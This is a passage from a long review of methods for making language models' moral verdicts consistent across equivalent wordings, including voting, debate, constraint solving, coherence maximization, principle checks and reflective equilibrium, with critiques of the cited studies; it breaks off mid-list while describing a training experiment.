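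Averaging the 12 sets gave four of the five models a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the 12 sets. The researchers call this an artefact of aggregation, which is fair if someone presents the ranking as a description of the model's values. But a developer who wants verdicts that don't depend on presentation order has good reason to average over both orders. Averaging over severity is harder to defend, because a mild betrayal and a grave one are different cases. The experiment averaged over order and severity together, so it does not show the effect of averaging only over equivalent versions.

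### Panels and debates

A developer can also poll several models in the hope that their biases partly cancel out, but one unreliable model can spoil a simple average. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) averaged moral ratings from four models and then added a fifth, deliberately unreliable one. The fifth model matched the new average more closely than any of the others. Adding it barely affected a method that weighted each model by its estimated reliability. But without known correct answers, such a method has to infer reliability largely from agreement among the models, so it might also discount the only model that gives the promise in the ladder case its proper weight.

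In a debate, models read one another's arguments before giving a final verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 Reddit conflicts that had divided commenters. Two models answered independently, then read each other's explanations and could revise their verdicts, for up to four rounds. Agreement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 rose from 66% in the first round to 91% by the end, and between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 54% to 83%.

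In debates between GPT-4.1 and Claude, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict 3.1% of the time and Claude 28.2%. When GPT-4.1 debated Gemini, the rates were 0.6% for GPT-4.1 and 41.2% for Gemini. The added agreement therefore came mostly from Claude and Gemini adopting the verdict of GPT-4.1, which judged the narrator not at fault far more often than they did.

The pattern changed when the models spoke in turn. When Claude went first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in the first round, compared with about 40% when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict when both models answered at once, but it usually followed Claude when it answered second. Speaking order is as morally irrelevant as option order, so debate can replace one arbitrary influence with another. Averaging over speaking orders would help, but it requires running each debate twice with two models and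 six times with three. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once, so their results do not show whether debated verdicts are more repeatable than ordinary ones.

Debate may also add little to a simple vote. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) studied debate in general and found that when groups of three began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, the final answer matched the initial majority 73% to 83% of the time. Debate often reinforced the majority's answer even when the majority was wrong.

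How often a group of models reaches consensus depends heavily on the rules of the debate. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), models representing three stakeholders in an ethical dilemma reached full agreement in only 6% of plain debates. When the system combined their requested changes into one proposal and required each model to accept or reject it, all three accepted in 78 of 82 debates. Some of that consensus probably came from a better proposal, but the models also could no longer ask for further changes.

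Discussion can also change the verdict. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss dilemmas in groups of two or three and rate how acceptable it was to harm someone for the greater good. All six models rated direct, personal harm as more acceptable after a discussion than alone, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Pooled across models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. It had no significant effect on ratings in dilemmas about impersonal harm, such as flipping a switch.

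A vote among copies of one model reinforces the verdict they already give most often, but a discussion among them can change which verdict is most common. A developer who has validated a single model's verdicts would therefore have to validate them again after adding a discussion.

### Choosing verdicts that fit together

Pooling gives every version the same verdict, so it cannot handle contrast pairs. A more general approach uses rules about how verdicts on different cases relate, and finds the set of verdicts that follows these rules while changing as few of the model's answers as possible.

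Suppose people agree on two rules for the ladder cases. First, the original and third-person versions must get the same verdict. Second, if telling the supervisor is permissible when the motive is a promotion, it must also be permissible when the motive is fear for the colleague. The model answers "permissible" with probability 0.6 on the original, 0.3 on the third-person version and 0.65 on the promotion version. Its majority verdicts are therefore "permissible", "wrong" and "permissible", which break the first rule.

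The penalty for overruling a majority verdict can be its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that verdict. More probable verdicts therefore have larger penalties. The penalties are 0.405 for the original, 0.847 for the third-person version and 0.619 for the promotion version. Only three sets of verdicts satisfy both rules.

| Original and third person | Promotion | Majority verdicts overruled | Total cost |
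|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible | Permissible | Third person | 0.847 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Original, promotion | 1.024 |
| Permissible | Wrong | Third person, promotion | 1.466 |

In the set with the lowest penalty, all three versions are permissible. Without the promotion version, the best answer would have been "wrong" for the other two, since overruling the original carries a smaller penalty than overruling the third-person version. The verdict on the promotion version therefore decided the whole set, and if the model reached it by overlooking the motive, that mistake determined all three verdicts.

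Computer scientists call this a weighted maximum satisfiability problem, or *MaxSAT*. Three cases have only eight combinations of verdicts, but 20 have more than a million, so larger problems need a program called a solver.

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) used a MaxSAT solver to combine human comments on Reddit dilemmas, rather than a model's own samples. GPT-5.1 recorded whether each comment attributed harm, intent, empathy and an apology to the narrator, and rated the quality of the comment's argument. Better arguments got more weight. The solver selected which of the four claims to accept, and a fixed rule turned the accepted claims into a verdict. On 600 divisive posts, the verdict differed from Reddit's official one 62% of the time. It agreed with human reviewers on 86% of a sample of 50 posts.

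These results are weak evidence for constraint solving. Each weighted constraint concerns only one of the four claims, so the solver's output is the same as a separate weighted vote on each claim. The 62% also does not measure disagreement with most commenters, because Reddit's official verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment. Most of the changes were from clearing the narrator to blaming them, which is unsurprising because the fixed rule assigns blame to the narrator for any intentional harm.

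### Internal coherence maximization

A solver needs someone to write the rules and apply them to each case. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) needs only a few simple rules and gets the remaining connections between cases from the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed it to label large sets of examples without human answers. It searches for labels that make one another predictable, using the score

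U = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its proposed label and P is the model's probability for that label when the prompt contains the other labelled examples. I is the number of pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, such as the rule that two different answers to a sum cannot both be correct. The number α sets the weight of predictability relative to the logical rules.

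A thousand examples have far too many combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM builds the set gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If two labels now break a logical rule, choose the permitted combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).
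5. Lower T gradually and repeat from step 2.

Accepting some changes for the worse early on helps the search escape a bad starting point. The final labels then serve as prompt examples or fine-tuning targets.

The table gives the accuracy of Llama models that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on ICM labels, reference labels, or GPT-4o labels. The reference labels were the correct answers, except on the third task, where they came from human annotators. The GPT-4o labels, used for the last column, were majority votes over ten answers to each example.

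| Task | ICM | Reference labels | GPT-4o votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

ICM performed nearly as well as training on correct answers and beat GPT-4o's votes on every task. This suggests that labelling examples jointly can work better than voting on each one separately, although the two sets of labels also came from different models. ICM depends on the model already having the relevant concept. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

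The logical rules alone would not be enough. Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, or the reverse, and that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, or the reverse. The rules allow only one claim in each pair to be true, but they still permit labelling both lying and cheating as more harmless. Only the model's existing concept of harmlessness favours labelling honesty and correct code that way instead.

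*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested ICM on moral judgments with four open models. On a sample of the crowdsourced judgments used to train Delphi, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model. On ETHICS, a benchmark of short moral scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on everyday wrongdoing, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian comparisons of which outcome is more pleasant. Both datasets were public before these models came out, so the models may have memorised some of the labels.

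Those figures measure agreement with human annotators, not consistency across wordings. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring consistency. It combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups, such as refugees and Buddhists, and checked whether the model affirmed the same rights for everyone. The error rate averaged 12.0% for the base models, 9.9% for their chat versions and 4.1% with ICM. But ICM rewards labels that predict one another, and labels do this easily when hundreds of sentences differ only in the name of a group, so the gain on reworded dilemmas could well be smaller.

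Labels can also be coherent because they all follow the wrong feature. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several related methods, though not ICM itself. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt added that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident about contested political opinions as about arithmetic. Moral verdicts could similarly follow the narrator's opinion of each case and still be highly coherent.

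### A theory of coherence

It is puzzling that a model can become more accurate by making its own answers fit together, since this adds no new information about the cases. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the information is already in the pretrained model. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. For verdicts v₁, v₂ and v₃ on the three ladder cases, this is

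coherence = log P(v₁) + log P(v₂ | v₁) + log P(v₃ | v₁, v₂).

The more probable a set of answers is, the shorter the code needed to describe it. Statisticians often penalize hypotheses with long descriptions, because a complicated hypothesis can fit a few labelled examples by chance. Qiu and colleagues consider such penalties for learning from a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. They prove that the best penalty, judged by a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, uses the closest available approximation to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that this approximation is, in practice, a pretrained language model. They describe debate as an exact form of coherence optimization and ICM as closely related to it.

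The difference between coherence and ICM's score can matter. Suppose the model is certain that the original and third-person versions deserve the same verdict, and gives a 10% probability to both being permissible and 90% to both being wrong. Once one verdict is fixed, the other is certain, so ICM's predictability term is equally high for both pairs of verdicts. Coherence favours "wrong", which is nine times as probable. Some philosophers similarly worry that reflective equilibrium amounts to circular reasoning when beliefs are supported only by one another.

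The theorem assumes that some cases have labels. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when coherence optimization achieves the same goal without any labels. Accuracy in the theorem also means matching the process that generated the answers. If that process is people writing about right and wrong, the most coherent verdicts are at best a consistent version of common moral opinion.

### When to report the vote share

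A single verdict doesn't show how close the vote was. If the model judges the ladder case permissible in nine of 15 answers, a user who asked for advice may learn more from that split than from the verdict alone, especially in cases that divide people.

But a model's vote share is a poor estimate of how people's judgments would divide. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 Reddit dilemmas with an average of 32 human judgments each, and sampled the same number of judgments from each of ten models. For the best models, the share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average. Mixing the models' judgments reduced the difference to 22 points.

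The gap was widest on the dilemmas that split people almost evenly, at about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models. On these cases, even the best models often gave nearly all their votes to one verdict, usually "acceptable". Chance explains only part of the gap, since two groups of 32 drawn from the same evenly divided population would differ by about 10 points on average. If a user assumes that a 90% vote for "permissible" means nine in ten people would approve, they will often be wrong.

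Fine-tuning can bring a model's predicted shares somewhat closer to the human ones. Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, trained three small models to predict how people had voted on which of two actions was less ethical. The cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the predicted shares match the human ones, fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.68–0.70. Predicting an even split every time would score ln 2, or about 0.69, so the trained models were hardly better than that. A second measure of fit improved more, by 5% to 29%. On longer personal stories, the cross-entropy after training was 0.60–0.67, a modest improvement on an even split.

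Estimating a vote share also takes many more answers than reaching a verdict. With 15 answers and a true share of 0.6, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points, too wide to distinguish 0.6 from 0.4. A margin of five points takes roughly 370 answers. Reading the model's probabilities directly, where possible, avoids this repeated sampling.

A single verdict is appropriate when an application has to act, for example by removing a post, or when nearly all answers to all versions agree. Otherwise, reporting a separate share for each version is better than pooling them. For example, if 12 out of 15 answers to the first-person version are "permissible" but only 5 out of 15 answers to the third-person version are, the verdict depends on who tells the story. Pooling the answers gives 17 out of 30, which hides this difference and looks like ordinary uncertainty.

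## Asking the model to check its verdict against a principle

A principle check can detect a stable verdict that contradicts the model's own principles, which voting can't do because it counts verdicts without using the reasons for them. The check may also reduce flips between equivalent cases, because a rule that covers both the original ladder case and the third-person version requires the same verdict on both.

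### The check on the ladder case

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer supplies a principle or asks the model to state one.
2. The model gives its verdict on the case.
3. The model decides whether the principle covers the case and, if so, whether the verdict conflicts with it.
4. If there is a conflict, the model revises the verdict or the principle and repeats the third step.

One example is the principle that one may break a confidence to prevent serious harm to the person who confided. If the model answers "permissible" on the original version and "wrong" on the third-person version, only the second verdict conflicts with the principle, and revising it makes the two verdicts agree.

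The promotion version is harder because "to prevent" can describe either the purpose of the disclosure or its effect. If it describes the effect, the principle permits the disclosure, since the supervisor learns of the danger whatever the motive. If it describes the purpose, the principle doesn't cover the case, because a rule that permits one kind of disclosure doesn't forbid the others. The table shows which verdicts pass under five principles.

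| Principle | Original and third person | Promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people with respect | Either verdict | Either verdict |
| Never reveal a confidence | Only "wrong" | Only "wrong" |
| You may reveal a confidence if your purpose is to prevent serious harm | Only "permissible" | Either verdict |
| You may reveal a confidence if, and only if, your purpose is to prevent serious harm | Only "permissible" | Only "wrong" |
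| You may reveal a confidence if, and only if, this prevents serious harm | Only "permissible" | Only "permissible" |

The first principle is too vague to help. A model can defend telling the supervisor as respect for the colleague's life, and silence as respect for his wishes, so the check finds no conflict and corrects none of the flips. A developer can catch this in advance by giving the model both verdicts on a few dozen cases and counting how many verdicts the principle rules out. But a precise principle can still lead to bad verdicts. A model that followed "Never reveal a confidence" would condemn the disclosure in every wording, even if it saved the man's life.

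The check is safer if it fixes the principle before the model sees the case and uses the same wording for every version. A model that writes a principle after each verdict can justify "permissible" on the original with "safety comes before secrecy" and "wrong" on the third-person version with "a promise binds even when breaking it would help". Each verdict then passes its own check, but the two are still inconsistent. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues raise a related concern that training a model to argue confidently for any assigned ethical framework could teach it to produce persuasive rationalizations for a predetermined verdict.

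Asking for reasons before the verdict is a weaker precaution. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this with their Reddit conflicts, the share of verdicts that blamed everyone or no one rose from 15.2% to 20.5%. Reasons may influence the verdict when they come first. But they aren't necessarily good reasons, and the model can still give different ones for each version.

### Supplying a rule of thumb

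In 2024, Bonagiri and colleagues tried a simple form of the method with no checking step. They asked GPT-3.5 moral questions and told it to keep a particular rule of thumb in mind. The rules came from an existing human-written collection, so the model did not choose or state a principle itself. On 500 selected questions, its score on SaGE, their measure of consistency across paraphrases, rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

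The true gain may be smaller, because the baseline SaGE score of 0.438 may be a copying error. In the main results, 0.438 is GPT-4's score and GPT-3.5 has 0.478, but the three other similarity scores in the baseline row are identical to GPT-3.5's. If the baseline should be 0.478, the gain falls from 0.11 to 0.07. The scores with and without the rules may also come from different questions, because the main results cover a tenth of the full question set, not the 500 selected questions.

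It is also unclear how much of the gain reflects more consistent verdicts. If GPT-3.5 repeats the supplied rule in each answer, the rules that SaGE compares will be more alike even if the verdicts are not. Given this advantage, the improvement seems modest.

Bonagiri and colleagues called the method naive and suggested that a system could select suitable rules while it answers. This could bring back the original problem. A system might pick a rule about promises when the ladder case opens with the confidence, and a rule about safety when it opens with the disclosure. The model would then follow both rules but give opposite verdicts on two equivalent versions of the case.

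### Reflect, stage by stage

A more complete version comes from Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*. Their method makes a chatbot's replies conform to a *constitution*, a written list of principles, without any training. The same model performs every stage:

1. It answers the user's question with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. It rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If every rating is at least 3, the answer goes to the user unchanged.
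3. If any rating is below 3, the model writes a critique that addresses the low-scoring principles, and then a revised answer.

The model writes the critique before the revision so that it can use the critique to shape the new answer, not to justify it afterwards. The model can repeat the last two stages, but Bell and colleagues used one round throughout.

They tested three models on 500 prompts from each of two collections of difficult or provocative requests. The constitutions contained 12 and 10 principles, including unusual ones such as "Avoid anthropocentrism", to test whether the method works for principles the models had not learned in training. GPT-4.1 judged the replies, and a score of 1 or 2 on a principle counted as a violation. The baseline already had the constitution in its prompt, so the table shows only the effect of checking and revising.

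| Model | Violations with 12 principles, before → after | Violations with 10 principles, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% → 3.5% | 10.4% → 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% → 13.3% | 16.9% → 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% → 2.9% | 13.8% → 7.7% |

Violations fell in all six comparisons, by about a quarter to four-fifths. The judge seems reasonably reliable, since it agreed with human raters on 81% to 89% of violations, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But Bell and colleagues suspect the judge favours replies that mention each principle explicitly, which would exaggerate the improvement.

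A similar weakness affects the model's ratings of its own answers. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 Mini on revised answers from Reflect, which raised its average score from 1.68 to 4.60 when the prompt contained no constitution. Yet running Reflect on a fine-tuned model could give worse results than running it on the original model. One explanation they offer is that the fine-tuned model had learned to name the principles, so answers that violated them no longer looked like violations. This suggests that a model checking a moral verdict may approve it because the accompanying text cites the right principle.

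With the 12-principle constitution, Reflect used five times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as the baseline. An adaptation of Self-Refine, an older method, used 28 times as many and reduced violations to 1.4%. Reflect's violation rate was more than twice as high, though Bell and colleagues describe the two rates as comparable. With a constitution of familiar principles such as honesty, Reflect still used 3.7 times as many tokens as the baseline, and violations fell only from 0.27% to 0.20%.

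None of these experiments measured moral verdicts, which raise a problem that mostly doesn't arise with chat replies. Suppose the constitution includes both "keep confidences" and "prevent serious harm". On the ladder case, "wrong" might score 5 on the first and 2 on the second, while "permissible" scores 2 and 5. Reflect acts on the lowest rating, so it would send either verdict back for revision. If the model then revised its verdict to satisfy the low-scoring principle, it would flip the verdict, and an equivalent pair that began with opposite verdicts would still have opposite verdicts. A chat reply can satisfy both principles by adding a sentence about the other side, but a one-word verdict can't, so the constitution has to specify which principle takes priority.

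A supplied principle may also fail to override what the model learned in training. When Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution, the model's replies became more combative, but it still didn't comply with the truly harmful requests. This is reassuring for safety, but it also means that a developer can't assume a verdict follows from the principle in the prompt, particularly if the principle is unpopular.

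### Asking for improvement without a specific principle

Some prompts just ask the model to make its answer more moral. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance stabilizes when the request is repeated over several rounds. They attribute this to the instructions activating moral concepts that reduce the model's uncertainty. This is useful, but the model could still settle on different verdicts for two versions of a case, as it could with voting on a single prompt.

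The model may also not understand what it is correcting. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, report that models can recognise immoral content in their output but struggle to identify its cause. They trace successful corrections to shortcuts based on patterns of phrasing in the fine-tuning data. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes existing prompting and fine-tuning methods as often brittle and reliant on shallow heuristics. If corrections depend on phrasing, they could easily treat two wordings of the same case differently, which is the inconsistency they are meant to fix.

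### Holding the model to one ethical framework

If the problem is vague or competing principles, a developer could require the model to reason within a single ethical theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested this in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, using 100 moral scenarios and six OpenAI models, including GPT-5. They independently varied whether the model reasoned in four set steps or answered freely, and whether it chose its own ethical considerations or had to use an assigned framework. The assigned frameworks were Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that derive morality from agreements between people. The table shows how often the verdict matched the benchmark's label.

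| | Free choice of framework | One assigned framework |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form answer | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The steps improved accuracy by seven points, but only when the model could combine frameworks. Huang and colleagues conclude that restricting a model to one framework is counterproductive.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Each score in the right-hand column is an average over all five frameworks, which sometimes lead to different verdicts. Suppose three of them permit the disclosure in the ladder case, two forbid it, and the label is "permissible". A model that applied every framework perfectly would score 60% on that case. The third of the four steps was also to consider multiple perspectives, which is hard to reconcile with an instruction to use only one. And the experiment measured agreement with labels rather than consistency.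 A model could apply utilitarianism identically to every wording of a case and still score badly on labels that reflect ordinary moral opinion.

Another of their tests is closer to consistency. They took 40 pieces of reasoning from two open models, 20 that kept the same dominant framework throughout and 20 that switched, and challenged each verdict with three kinds of persuasion. The models changed or modified their position in 68% of challenges when the reasoning had kept to one framework, and in 88% when it had switched. The difference was largest when the challenger reframed the case in terms of consequences, at 40% against 80%. However, the 120 challenges involved only 40 pieces of reasoning, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.015 suggests. Difficult cases may also make models both switch frameworks more often and give up their verdicts more easily. The test only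 sorted reasoning that the models had produced by themselves. Assigning them a framework would show whether keeping to one makes their verdicts firmer.

Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions within single frameworks, but they tested only four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote a set of three prompts in the style of each framework: duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. They gave all 36 prompts to GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the three answers to each set pair by pair.

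The paper's headline contradiction rate of 78% comes from one scenario, in which someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Seven of the nine pairs of answers to the duty-based prompts contradicted each other there. Over all four scenarios, the individual results imply contradiction rates of 25% for duty-based ethics, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics. (The paper reports 22% and 14% for the last two, which don't match its individual results.) About 18% of all pairs conflicted, and Llama produced more than half of the conflicts.

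Even these lower rates probably overstate the inconsistency. The prompts never named the framework, and some were worded to support opposite conclusions. One described the lie as a violation of the duty to tell the truth, another described telling the truth as rigid rule-following that harms a vulnerable person, and both included the question of whether this was morally correct. A model's answer of "not entirely" to both might only reflect the difficulty of the case.

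The definition of a conflict was also loose. In one example, Llama first wrote that the morality of the lie depends on motivations and consequences, and later that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this pair as a conflict because the two statements "do not completely align", but a person could consistently hold both. Their experiment shows that hinting at a framework doesn't reliably make a small model follow it. A fair test of the method would state the framework's rule explicitly and vary only morally irrelevant details. Developers can also train a model toward one framework instead of relying on the prompt.

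### Rechecking in the model's reasoning

Models that reason at length often check their conclusions without being asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied this in 9,831 reasoning traces from Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. Another model labeled where these models tested a conclusion against the facts, reconsidered a first impression or weighed another interpretation. Its labels matched human labels 87% of the time.

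Such rechecking appeared in 45.8% of the reasoning and was associated with less stable verdicts. A model's verdicts agreed across the three prompt formats only 37.9% of the time when it rechecked under all three, compared with 76.2% when it never rechecked.

The ambiguity of the conflicts, rather than rechecking itself, probably explains most of the link between rechecking and instability. When one model rechecked on a conflict, the others did so on the same conflict 85.2% of the time.

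Comparing models on the same conflicts partly avoids this problem. QwQ-32B had a high rechecking rate (63%) and was also the least stable, changing 22.9% of its verdicts compared with 17% to 19% for the other reasoning models. Its reasoning often cycled through alternatives with phrases like "but wait" without settling on one. One model is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model needs something fixed to check its verdict against. Without a principle, it can keep generating considerations on both sides, and its verdict may depend on where it stops.

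To find out whether rechecking helps, a researcher would have to assign it at random, with and without a stated principle, and compare flip rates on the same equivalent pairs. Until someone does this, spontaneous rechecking is more useful as a warning sign. Observing it takes no extra work, and a developer could use it to decide which verdicts to sample again or refer to a person.

### Showing both cases together

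Besides checking its verdict against a principle, the model could compare it with its verdict on the equivalent case. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) provides good evidence on how people respond to this kind of comparison. In the experiment, 1,313 participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale and then had a chance to judge them again.

For the second round, participants were assigned to one of three groups. One group again saw the cases on separate screens, while another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. The third group also saw them together, but first looked at their own earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences between the two ratings in each pair, and it ranges from 0 to 25.

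| Second round | Average score, before → after | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 5.11 → 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 → 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Both cases, after a question about consistency | 5.26 → 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

Seeing both cases together clearly reduced inconsistency more than judging them separately again (p < 0.001). The explicit question about consistency may have added nothing. The difference between the 38% and 48% reductions was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), and its size depends on averaging each person's percentage reduction, which gives a lot of weight to people who were initially only slightly inconsistent. The reductions calculated from group averages were 42% and 46%, and the share of inconsistencies that people fully resolved was nearly the same in both groups.

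Noticing an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some participants became more consistent without noticing that they had been inconsistent, and others noticed an inconsistency and left it in place. If models resemble people in this respect, a check that stops once the model identifies a conflict would be incomplete.

The equivalent for a language model is to put the original and third-person versions in one prompt and ask for a verdict on each. This takes less computation than a chain of critiques and doesn't require anyone to write a principle. But as with pooled votes, the system has to write the second version itself and may do it badly. The model might also infer from the layout that the two answers should match. Running the same prompt with the original and promotion versions would reveal this, because a model that was just matching its answers would give those two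 the same verdict as well.

Who does the checking could also matter. In two experiments with 814 and 1,623 participants in the United Kingdom, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people spot inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own (*Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?*). A developer could give a model's two verdicts to a fresh copy of the model and present them as someone else's. This would need testing, since the fresh copy has the same weights and therefore many of the same blind spots.

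### Changing the principle instead of the verdict

So far, most of these checks have treated the principle as fixed. Reflective equilibrium, the method Delphi's creators invoked, also lets a philosopher change the principle, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that some "bite the bullet" and give up a judgment to keep an appealing principle.

The argument for letting the model revise both its verdicts and its principle is that either can be mistaken. Suppose a model has judged 20 cases about secrets and starts from the principle "never reveal a confidence", which conflicts with six of its verdicts, including the one on the ladder case. If the principle is fixed, the model has to reverse all six. Adding an exception for disclosures meant to prevent serious harm to the person who confided leaves only one verdict to reverse.

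Too much freedom to revise is also a problem, because six separate exceptions would fit all 20 verdicts. That principle would only be a list of what the model had already decided. One remedy is to charge a price for each exception:

cost = verdicts reversed + μ × exceptions added,

where μ is the number of reversed verdicts that one exception is worth. If μ = 2, the original principle costs 6, the principle with one exception costs 1 + 2 = 3, and the principle with six exceptions costs 12. The middle option wins. The choice of μ is itself a judgment about how much simplicity matters, and at μ = 6 the model would keep the original principle and reverse all six verdicts. Philosophers have built more elaborate formal models of the process. Qiu and colleagues mention one from 2021 that combines classical logic with optimization, and a later one that adds an element of chance.

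*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) applies the idea to how companies train models. In constitutional AI, developed at Anthropic, a model critiques and improves its answers according to principles that people wrote in advance. Brophy sees a resemblance to reflective equilibrium but objects that the model's judgments about cases can't lead to changes in the text of the principles, though the model can reinterpret them. He recommends *wide* reflective equilibrium, which seeks agreement among moral principles, judgments about cases, and background theories from fields such as psychology and social science.

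The oldest objection to this method is that coherence can't correct bad initial judgments. If those judgments reflect prejudice, principles that fit them will too. Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, states the objection in terms of cultural conditioning and defends the method against it. In the usual defence, which Brophy also gives, people first discard judgments they made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest, then test the rest against background theories that have independent support. For example, research on framing effects could give someone a reason to distrust a verdict that depends on how the story opens.

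Discarding hasty judgments and appealing to background theories both work less well for a language model. A model's hasty judgments can be roughly identified as verdicts that change when the prompt is repeated or reworded. Dropping them removes noise but leaves stable errors, such as giving promises too little weight in every case. Background theories are an even weaker safeguard if the model supplies them itself, since its psychological theories, principles and verdicts all come from the same training. Independent support would have to come from outside the model, for instance from experiments on people or from reviewers who disagree with its verdicts.

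Brophy also accepts that different starting points can lead to different equilibria, each coherent, and suggests comparing them by scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. This may be tolerable or even healthy in moral philosophy, but in a deployed model it can reproduce the original inconsistency. If the model revises its principles separately in each conversation, it may reach one equilibrium when a user tells the ladder story in the first person and a different one when a user tells it in the third person. Developers who want two-way revision would do better to carry it out in advance on a large set of cases, have people review the resulting principles, and then apply the same text in every conversation until the next review.

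## When verdicts become consistent and stay wrong

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 equivalent pairs for which everyone agrees on the right verdict. The model is right on both versions of 60 pairs, wrong on both versions of 20, and gives conflicting verdicts on the other 20. Its verdicts agree on 80% of the pairs, and its accuracy is 70% (140 of 200 verdicts). A method that resolves every conflict raises agreement to 100%. Accuracy is then 80% if the method always picks the right verdict, 60% if it always picks the wrong one, and 70% if it picks each half the time.

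In general, if s is the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts and q is the share of those conflicts that end in the right verdict,

change in accuracy = s(q − ½).

Resolving conflicts therefore improves accuracy only if the model settles on the right verdict in more than half of them. Suppose the method teaches the model to repeat its first-person verdicts on the third-person versions, and the first-person verdict was right in only 5 of the 20 conflicts. Accuracy then falls to 65%, even though the model no longer contradicts itself.

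Any test of agreement counts the 20 pairs with two wrong verdicts as successes, before and after the method is applied. The formula also assumes the method doesn't change the agreeing pairs, but training changes the weights behind every verdict and can make right verdicts wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues compared consistency with accuracy in only nine models and used no moral cases, so their results can't show which outcome is typical. Two experiments from 2026 are more informative because they measured models before and after training.

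### Rewarding good arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried to improve moral judgment rather than consistency. They reasoned that models that argue well are more likely to judge well, so they rewarded a model for the quality of its arguments and then tested its verdicts.

They took their training dilemmas from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A language model extracted 185 conflicts and translated each into logic, as a premise P and two duties, D₁ and D₂. A solver then kept the 156 conflicts in which P was compatible with each duty separately but not with both together. In the ladder case, the employee can keep the secret or warn the supervisor, but she can't do both.

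This check was meant to exclude cases with an easy compromise, but the solver works only from the translation. If the translation omits that the employee could persuade her colleague to tell the supervisor himself, the case passes even though a compromise exists. The logic also can't express that one duty outweighs another, and a verdict usually depends on which duty does.

Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one for each of five ethical frameworks. The model in training was Gemma-4 4B, a small open model from Google, and it also served as the judge:

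1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, each arguing from the assigned framework.
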